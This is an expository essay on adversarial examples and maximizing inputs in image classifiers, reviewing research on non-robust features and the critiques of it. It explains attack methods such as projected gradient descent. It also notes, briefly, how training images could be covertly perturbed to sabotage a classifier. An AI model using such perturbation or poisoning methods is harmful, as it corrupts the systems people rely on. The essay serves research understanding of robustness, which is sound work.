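# Non-Robust Predictive Features and What Unnatural Maximizing Inputs Show About Learned Concepts

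## Adversarial examples, maximizing inputs and three ways to read them

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of categories, such as "cat", "truck" or "airplane". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting internal numbers, called weights, until the network's scores match the labels on a large collection of pictures. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs but respond strangely to pictures built by searching for a particular response. An adversarial example is an ordinary picture with a slight change, usually too small for people to see, that makes the network misclassify it. A maximizing input is the picture found by searching for the highest score the network will give a category, without requiring the picture to stay close to a photograph. For most networks, the maximizing input for "cat" looks like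 television static.

AI safety researchers care about this because an AI system might learn what "good" means from examples, much as a classifier learns "cat". If it then searches for whatever scores highest on that learned concept, it will reach the same sort of extremes.

### From pixels to scores

To a network, a picture is a list of numbers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers. Networks for larger photographs often take 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies some simple nonlinear function (setting negative values to zero, for instance). The last layer produces one score $S_c$ for each class $c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive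 numbers that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Researchers call $P_c$ the network's probability or confidence for the class. These names can mislead, because $P_c$ depends only on how the class's score compares with the other scores. $P_{cat}$, for example, can approach 100% either because the cat score rose or because the other scores fell.

The whole calculation is smooth enough for calculus, so we can compute how much the cat score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change for all the pixels form the gradient of the score, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes them in a single backward pass. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights on fixed pictures, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the weights fixed and used it to change the picture. Near any given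 picture, the score behaves roughly like a sum of the pixels weighted by the gradient, so adding a small multiple of the gradient to the picture raises the score. Gradient ascent repeats this step, recomputing the gradient at each new picture.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how tiny changes can add up in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose there are $n$ values, the weights have average size $m$, and no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 picture with values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 8/255, a common choice, the rise is about $96m$. This is the same as moving 96 values of average weight across their full range, though each value has moved by only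 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because about half the changes push the score the wrong way and mostly cancel the rest.

### Searching close to a photograph

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a picture $x$ and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign that label to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found such a change for every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. One of these was AlexNet, a network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet classified a set of photographs correctly, but labeled all of them "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

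They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

The more puzzling discovery was transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another, even though the change was tuned to the first network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Altered digits that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1,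 the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise. Transfer was far from complete, but it occurred even between networks that shared no training images.

Most later work uses a simpler search, projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

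Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ does worse on the true label $y$. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which each pixel should move, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. If a pixel now differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from its value in the original photograph, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit, which keeps the search in a small box (the literature calls it a "ball") around the photograph. To aim for a particular wrong class, an attacker lowers the loss for that class instead. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The end points were far apart but had nearly identical losses, so a photograph has many adversarial examples around it, and they are about equally bad.

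The same search supplies the main defence. Standard training chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss on the labelled pictures. Adversarial training chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss on the worst picture inside each ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The training program attacks each picture with projected gradient descent, updates the weights on the altered picture with its original label, and repeats the process with the new weights. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. A CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on ordinary test pictures after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, it scored 45.8%, while the standard network's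 accuracy under such attacks is close to zero. Later networks do better, and one examined in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) withstood a battery of strong attacks on 71% of the test pictures. This is still well short of human vision, since changes of this size do not fool people.

### Searching from noise

Following the same gradient without a starting photograph or a ball around it produces maximizing inputs. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and used gradient ascent to maximize the class score $S_c$ minus a penalty on large pixel values. They used $S_c$ instead of $P_c$ because, as noted above, a search can raise $P_c$ just by lowering the other classes' scores. The resulting images are ghostly, but parts of the intended object are visible in them.

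Salvatore and colleagues used a simpler method. They started with random pixel values, adjusted them step by step to increase the logarithm of $P_c$, clipped the pixels to their legal range after every step, and stopped once the confidence passed 90%. This finds an input the network is confident about, but not necessarily the highest-scoring one, which nobody knows how to find for a large network. Nearly all the results look like noise. The exceptions are some recognizable horses, dogs and deer from the most robust networks.

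Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made such images famous in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), using artificial evolution rather than gradients. They mutated images at random and kept the one the network scored highest for each class, hoping to get recognizable pictures. In one version, each pixel mutated separately, and on MNIST this produced static that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, the same method reached a median confidence of only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had images above 99%.

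A second version evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence on ImageNet reached 88% in 5,000 generations. People could not name the objects in these pictures, but they could often see the connection once told the label. For example, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has orange against the blue of water. Gradient ascent produced a third kind of image, again with 99.99% confidence and mostly unrecognizable.

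Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the formula-based pictures transferred between networks. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave pictures evolved for the first the same top label 64% of the time. When the networks had different designs, the labels matched about 20% of the time. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match 0.1% of the time, so the networks respond to some of the same things in the pictures. High confidence transferred much less often, with only 6% of the pictures getting the same label at more than 99% confidence from both networks of the same design.

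### Three readings

A decade later, there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, according to a review of the theories by Salvatore and colleagues. Researchers take three main positions on what a network has learned.

On the **wrong-concept reading**, the network never learned "cat" but learned something else that matches it on photographs and differs from it on other inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues took this view when they compared classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occuring data". If this reading is right, a human judge should see less and less of a cat as the search raises the cat score. Explaining what the network responded to should not change the judge's verdict, because the pattern has nothing to do with cats.

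On the **alien-concept reading**, however, a judge's first impression can't settle the matter, because people might be missing something. This reading comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which uses "feature" for any function that takes an input and returns a number, such as a score for how furry an image is. A robust feature still predicts the label after the worst allowed small change to the picture. A non-robust feature predicts the label on natural pictures, but a small change can make it indicate the wrong label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well, and a network will use both kinds of feature. Adversarial changes then work by flipping patterns that carry real information about the class.

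If the alien-concept reading is right and the patterns are in the data, adversarial examples should transfer: a second network trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same patterns and misclassify the same altered inputs. The transfer results fit this prediction, but they are weaker support than they look, because two networks can also share a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks all behave somewhat like a simple linear classifier trained on the same data. They made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. Where both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues' argument also covers only small changes to photographs, and it takes a further step to say that a full-blown maximizing input is made of the same informative patterns.

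On the **artifact reading**, the strangeness comes from the search, or from the geometry of networks with very many inputs, so the image reveals little about the concept the network uses on natural pictures. This reading predicts that a different search on the same network will return a different-looking image. The three kinds of picture from Nguyen and colleagues fit that prediction, at least on the surface. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in an appendix, attributing the rich structure of the evolved pictures to "the priors encoded in their search procedures". They also showed that very little searching is needed. They drew random noise and moved it one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, which fooled the network about 75% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. This experiment gives less clear support to the artifact reading as a whole, because if a single step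 from noise is enough, the search can hardly explain why the network sees the class in the picture, only why the picture looks the way it does.

The readings can be combined, as the appearance of Goodfellow and colleagues under two headings suggests. They may also hold for different inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from what it calls "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs, since they claimed that non-robust features cause adversarial examples but never that these features are the only cause.

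## Evidence that small perturbations carry real information about the class

The alien-concept reading depends on the claim that adversarial changes carry real information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on adversarially changed pictures whose labels look plainly wrong to a person. The networks then classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance, so they must have learned real information about the classes from changes that people can hardly see.

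### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a problem with two classes, where the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. Each feature $f$ has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, after shifting and scaling. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The left side is an average over pictures $x$ and labels $y$ from the data distribution $D$. If the two classes are equally common, it equals the correlation between the feature and the label, so a value near 1 means the feature nearly determines the class. A negative value is just as informative, since the feature becomes useful when its sign is reversed.

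A robust feature, formally a $\gamma$-robustly useful one for some $\gamma > 0$, also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so the attacker can push its average below zero.

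A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. A neural network's last layer does much the same with the numbers it receives from the layer before, the penultimate layer. In the simplest version, training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Nothing in this expression refers to $\delta$, which is why standard training does not favour robust features.

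### How weak pixels add up

A feature can be an excellent guide to the class and still be easy to reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of how this happens. Suppose a picture has 2,500 pixels, and each pixel's value is 0.05 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 52% of the time. Averaging all 2,500 pixels keeps the mean at 0.05 times the label but divides the noise by $\sqrt{2500} = 50$, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean is now 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.4% of the time.

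An attacker who may shift each pixel by 0.1, a tenth of the noise, can move every pixel against the label. The average of the pixels then has a mean of −0.05 times the label, and its sign matches the label only 0.6% of the time. Suppose the image also has one strong pixel, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The same shift turns a 1 into 0.9 without changing its sign, so this pixel is still right 95% of the time.

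The average, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.93, which the attack changes to −0.93. The strong pixel has a slightly lower usefulness of 0.90, but the attack reduces it only to 0.80. A training method that accounts only for usefulness will rely on the average.

After the attack, the weak pixels of one class have exactly the distribution that the other class's weak pixels normally have, so more data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues used this to prove a limit for any classifier. If the strong pixel matches the label with probability $p$ and the classifier errs on a fraction $e$ of ordinary inputs, then its accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. With $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack.

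The multiplier arises because an attack can make inputs of one class look like ordinary inputs of the other. When an attacker shifts the weak pixels of a class +1 input whose strong pixel is correct, the result looks the same as an ordinary class −1 input whose strong pixel is wrong. Only 5% of ordinary inputs have a wrong strong pixel, but a very accurate classifier must get nearly all of them right, which it can do only by relying on the weak pixels. It will then misclassify the attacked inputs that look like them, which come from the other 95%.

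This could explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, since the network has to give up evidence that is good but fragile. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave such pixels none. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) extends the theory to a two-layer neural network, proving that standard training on a certain kind of structured data mainly learns the non-robust feature. But theorists designed these data, so the proof doesn't show whether real photographs contain anything similar.

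### Four rebuilt training sets

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in CIFAR-10 and in Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". Since nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, they used a trained network to rebuild the training pictures so that only certain features still matched the labels. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures to see what it learned.

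For the robust training set, they began with an adversarially trained network. They fed it a training picture $x$ and recorded $g(x)$, the activations of the penultimate layer. They then took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its activations were close to $g(x)$:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The adjusted picture $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Features that the network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the starting picture. Because that picture was chosen at random, its class is unrelated to the new label, so these features do little to help a new network predict the label.

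The non-robust training set came from the same procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. Its pictures still look like the starting pictures, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person. A picture might look like a truck but carry the label "frog" and produce the same kind of internal activations in the standard network as a picture of a frog.

The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. The attacks limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by less than 1% of its range.

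| Training method and pictures | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a fairly robust network, even though training included no attacks. This is hard to explain if standard training causes the vulnerability regardless of the data. Training on the non-robust set gave high accuracy but no robustness, despite the set's strange labels. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the new networks weren't simply copying the old network's weights.

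However, the network trained on the robust set is much easier to fool than the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a larger gap in a replication. With perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, the adversarially trained network scored 61.6% and the network trained on the robust set scored 2.0%. When the researchers repeated the rebuilding procedure using the network trained on the robust set, the resulting pictures resembled the non-robust set. That network had apparently found non-robust features in pictures meant to exclude them.

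*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that a classifier able to learn only from non-robust features scored well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful. The two kinds of feature seem to be entangled, so filtering a dataset may never separate them fully.

The other two training sets, which are the core of the argument, use ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and chose a target class for each training picture. They then used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to change the picture by at most 0.5 so that the network would assign it to the target class, and replaced the true label with the target. For the random-label set, they drew the target at random from all the classes. For the permuted-label set, they always used the next class in the list, so every altered cat was labeled "deer" and every altered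 deer was labeled "dog".

They then trained new networks from scratch on these pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the network trained on random labels scored 63.3% and the one trained on permuted labels scored 43.7%. Training on the original data gave 95.3%. The corresponding scores on Restricted ImageNet were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%. These are harder to compare with chance because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on are dogs. Always answering "dog" would score about 58% if every category had equally many test pictures. However, training on the permuted labels would not favour that answer, because the altered dogs carried another class's label.

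If adversarial changes merely exploited mistakes, the first network would be responding to some quirk that has nothing to do with cats or deer in ordinary photographs. The attack would change that quirk, and the second network would learn to associate it with the new label. Because the quirk doesn't help classify ordinary photographs, the second network should do no better than guessing on them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, used this reasoning to explain what the experiment rules out.

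### Why the permuted labels are a stronger test

The random-label result could also come from robust features, because an attack can shift them slightly and a new network might learn from the shift. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a very robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by only 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. But the attack moves it up by 0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and down by 0.1 in pictures labelled "dog", which creates a small correlation in the right direction. A network could learn what cats look like from that correlation alone, without any non-robust features.

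Permuting the labels closes the loophole by making the robust features misleading. Suppose the altered cats are all labeled "dog" and the altered dogs are all labeled "cat". The attack moves the feature from 1 to 0.9 in the cat pictures, so a high value still goes with the label "dog". A network that learns this feature will label ordinary cats as dogs. To classify ordinary cats correctly, a network has to learn something that the attack reversed.

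The network can therefore predict the training labels in two ways. It can learn to call cat-shaped things "deer", or to call things with faint deer patterns "deer". Only the second rule gives true answers on ordinary pictures. To compare the two rules, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels. The network matched the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on the faint patterns.

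They also repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. Small changes can't easily fool such a network, so these perturbations should contain few useful non-robust features. With permuted labels, the new network matched the true label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, as one would expect if it had learned the visible shapes. With random labels it still scored 25.2%, well above chance, which suggests that the loophole is real. (Experiments that measure this leakage directly, along with others that question what the new networks learn, come in the next section.)

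The permuted-label result has held up, although its size varies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 33.4% accuracy for permuted labels and 62.0% for random ones. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the permuted version with a smaller network and two other attack settings. With a limit on straight-line distance, the new network matched the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time. With a per-pixel limit, it matched the true label less often (23.7%) than the shifted one (40.4%). Accuracy in every version was above the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations contain information about the classes. Whether a network relies more on that information or on the visible shapes seems to depend on the details of the attack.

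Nakkiran also pointed out that the same method could be used to sabotage a training set. Suppose someone perturbs each training picture towards the next class but keeps the correct label. Faint patterns of "deer" now appear in pictures labelled "cat", and a network that learns this association will classify ordinary deer as cats. By symmetry with the original experiment, the network would predict the previous class on CIFAR-10 about 43.7% of the time, even though every training label is correct and every picture looks normal.

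### Other pictures, and pictures nobody has altered

Researchers have used the same CIFAR-10 test set for years, so results on it might reflect peculiarities of that one collection. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers built to resemble the original. The network trained on random labels scored 55%, and the one trained on permuted labels scored 44%.

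In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. The new network beat chance by a wide margin on all five. Its accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest images for diagnosing pneumonia, against 50% for guessing. They did not run the permuted version, so leakage through robust features could account for some of this accuracy.

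These experiments show that networks can learn from non-robust features. It is harder to say how much an ordinary network relies on them when it classifies ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Both were right on 66.1%. The standard network alone was right on another 10.0%, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4.3%. If non-robust features explain the difference, they help the standard network more often than they mislead it.

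Any two networks will disagree about some pictures, so non-robust features can't explain all of these percentages. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the features' effect by removing fine detail from the pictures. On pictures that only the standard network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%. On pictures that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, a milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%. Some change in each direction was inevitable, because the researchers had selected pictures that the standard network got either all right or all wrong. The first drop is still large compared with the result on pictures that both networks had classified correctly, where the standard network's accuracy was 85.1% after the milder filter.

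The effect of fine detail also depended heavily on its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail from pictures that misled the standard network with the coarse shapes of pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The hybrids received the original wrong label only 0.17% of the time. At least for these misleading cues, a non-robust feature that suggests "cat" in one picture may not do so in another.

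### Transfer between architectures

If the alien-concept reading is right, adversarial examples should transfer between classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had already predicted this for the weak pixels in their data. Any accurate classifier trained on that data must use those pixels, so shifting them fools every such classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues made a more specific prediction. Some network architectures may be better than others at picking up the features that a given network uses, and these should be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for that network. To test this, they made a permuted-label set with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture did on ordinary test pictures, the more it had presumably learned the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then trained the same five architectures on normal data and attacked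 them with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. Architectures that had learned more from the permuted set were also easier to fool. The pattern held when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

This result connects transfer to learning useful information, rather than only showing that transfer occurs. Consistent with this, Nakkiran later built perturbations that don't transfer, and networks could not learn the true classes from them. However, five architectures are a small sample, and similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both results. The permuted-label accuracy is the evidence that the shared part reflects real information about the classes rather than shared mistakes.

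### Two ways to measure distance

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how we measure distance, and people chose the distance measure used in these attacks. Ilyas and colleagues studied a simple model in which the data determine a different measure, and vulnerability to the attacks comes from the mismatch between the two.

In the model, each class is a cloud of points with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution. The centres of the clouds are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and both have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier computes

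$$\text{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the spread, so a direction in which the points hardly vary gets a large weight. The corresponding Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between two points, but the attacker's limit is in ordinary straight-line distance.

In a made-up example, a classifier uses two measurements to tell two classes apart. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it gives the right class about 95% of the time. The second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so it gives the right class 99.4% of the time. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, or about 2.8 and 62.5, and adds the results to get a score. An attacker counts a shift of 0.2 as equally small in either measurement. In the first, that shift is a third of a standard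 deviation and lowers the score by about 0.6. In the second, it is five standard deviations and lowers the score by 12.5, which is enough to reverse a typical score of 9.

The first of three theorems gives the extra loss that an attacker can cause, assuming that the attacker pays a penalty for larger changes. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the variances in the $d$ directions and $C$ sets the size of the penalty, the extra loss is

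$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is lowest when all directions have the same variance, which is when the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With $C = 2$ and two directions, variances of 1 and 1 give an extra loss of 6. Variances of 1.4 and 0.6 have the same total but give an extra loss of about 36, nearly all of it from the direction with variance 0.6.

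The second theorem describes what adversarial training does. The classifier still learns the correct centres, but it behaves as if the spread were

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix (equal spread in every direction) and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. With no attacker, $\lambda$ is infinite and the formula returns $\Sigma$. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights in the two-measurement case change from 2.8 and 62.5 to about 1.8 and 0.9. The classifier now relies mostly on the measurement that is harder to reverse, even though the other is the better guide to the class.

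According to the third theorem, adversarial training can also bring the gradient closer to the line between the class centres. In the same two-measurement case, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from about 82 degrees to about 20. This may be why a standard image classifier's gradient looks like noise to people, while an adversarially trained classifier's gradient tends to follow the visible object. The standard classifier's score rises fastest along the narrow direction, and moving that way barely changes the picture in straight-line distance.

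Real photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds, and the second theorem covers only attackers up to a certain strength, in a slightly simplified version of the problem. The model also doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues gave another example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one.

### Objections to the definition

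The experiments are more convincing than the definition of a non-robust feature, and two critics argued that it takes in too much. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied linear features, which are weighted sums of pixels. If the weights are $a$, scaling the feature to variance 1 means dividing by $\|a\|_\Sigma$, the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The usefulness that remains under attack then splits into two parts:

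$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first part is the ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can subtract from it. The term $\|a\|_*$ measures how strongly the weights respond to the allowed kind of change. For a per-pixel limit, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Goh computed the usefulness and robustness of a standard set of linear features, the singular vectors of the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Features made of fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and none was both useful and non-robust. He could build such a feature by adding up many weak ones, as in the example with 2,500 pixels. But he could also build one by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust feature unrelated to the class.

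A feature can be useful and non-robust even if its fragile part contains no information about the class. Suppose the strong pixel from earlier, which has a usefulness of 0.90, is combined with a pixel of pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Scaling the noise pixel to variance 1 multiplies it by 100, so a shift of 0.1 changes it by 10. An equal mix of the two, rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.64, which an attacker can reduce to about −6.5, so it meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Its usefulness comes entirely from the strong pixel, while the noise makes it fragile. If real networks' non-robust features were like this, adversarial changes would contain no information about the class.

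Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that the permuted-label experiment rules them out as an explanation of the results. An attack on a mixed feature would reverse only the noise, so the strong pixel would keep its original value and be paired with the wrong label. A network trained on these pictures would then misclassify ordinary ones, but the networks in the experiment learned the true classes. Goh had also noticed this, and called it surprising that the experiment could separate two cases that the definition could not. The empirical claim therefore stands, but the field still lacks a definition that matches it.

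Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because under it every data distribution has non-robust features. A feature can be any function, so for every robust feature there is also a non-robust one that gives identical values on the data. For example, if one feature is a robust measure of furriness, another can equal furriness on every natural photograph and minus furriness on everything else. The second feature is exactly as useful as the first on natural data, but almost any tiny change takes a photograph outside the natural set and reverses the feature's sign. Since the same construction works for any robust feature, we learn nothing about cats or photographs from the existence of such a function.

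This is a fair criticism of the formal definition, and Engstrom and colleagues did not answer it directly. It weakens the experiments less, because they did not rely on a function merely existing. A new network trained on the permuted-label set could have learned the simple rule that cat-shaped things are "deer", but it often learned patterns that predict the true class of ordinary photographs. So ordinary training does find these patterns. However, "non-robust feature" then no longer describes the data alone, because it also depends on what a given kind of network tends to learn. Engstrom and colleagues conceded something close to this when they wrote that only certain architectures might be able to learn such features.

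Later work has tried to define features more precisely. Most researchers treat the activations of the penultimate layer as the features. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) instead derives them from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a network learns. The kernel can be split into components, some useful and robust, others useful but non-robust. Each component is a specific function that researchers can examine, though the approximation may differ from the network they want to understand.

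### A human-centred phenomenon

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The line between robust and non-robust features depends on $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes, and people choose $\Delta$ to contain changes they consider unimportant. Accuracy on ordinary data gives no reason to draw the line there. Getting a network to use the features people use therefore requires building that preference into its training.

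The medical results complicate this conclusion. Mouton and colleagues also tested their networks on images with altered contrast, blur, noise or compression, changes that could plausibly occur in practice. On the tissue slides, the standard network scored 88.6% on normal images and 24.9% on altered ones, while the adversarially trained network scored 76.1% and 45.8%. Adversarial training did better on altered images in four of the five collections. A hospital whose images vary would therefore have reason to distrust fragile features even if it cared only about correct diagnoses and not about whether doctors can see the features. The patterns are informative about the class under the conditions in which the network learned them, but not necessarily under others.

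Second, Ilyas and colleagues argued that many methods for explaining what a network has learned hide features the network uses. These methods impose a visual prior, a built-in preference for explanations that look natural, such as ones with smooth shapes rather than speckle. If a network recognizes cats partly by patterns that look like static, an explanation without static will be easier to understand but less faithful to the network. They therefore expected that no explanation of a standard network could be both fully faithful and meaningful to people, and saw training the network differently as the remedy.

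## Challenges to the claim that these features are real

Within three months of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, other researchers had published experiments that challenged it. Almost everyone accepted that a new network can learn to recognize ordinary cats from pictures with seemingly wrong labels, but critics disputed what the network learns from. It might be using visible shapes or copying quirks of the first network. Later critics asked whether the faint patterns still matter under other kinds of training. Language models have since passed on traits to other networks through data that look meaningless.

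### Visible features in the perturbations

In the random-label training set, an attack can nudge visible features slightly towards the new label, and a network might learn from these nudges alone. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how large this leakage could be. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one per class, each a weighted sum of pixels. Because these features are so simple, we can calculate exactly how much an attacker can change them, and Goh confirmed that they met a standard of robustness for changes of up to 0.25 in straight-line distance. He then trained a new linear classifier on the rebuilt training sets, using only these ten numbers for each picture.

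The new classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures with the random labels, but only 6.81% with the permuted labels, which is worse than guessing. We should expect the lower score if visible features point to the wrong class in the permuted set, as Engstrom and colleagues had argued they do.

Goh compared the 23.5% accuracy of his ten features with a total of 88%, but he seems to have taken that total from the wrong dataset. The original results give 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so his features reach 13.5 points above chance, compared with 53.3 for the full network. They therefore account for about a quarter of the effect, instead of about a sixth if the total were 88%.

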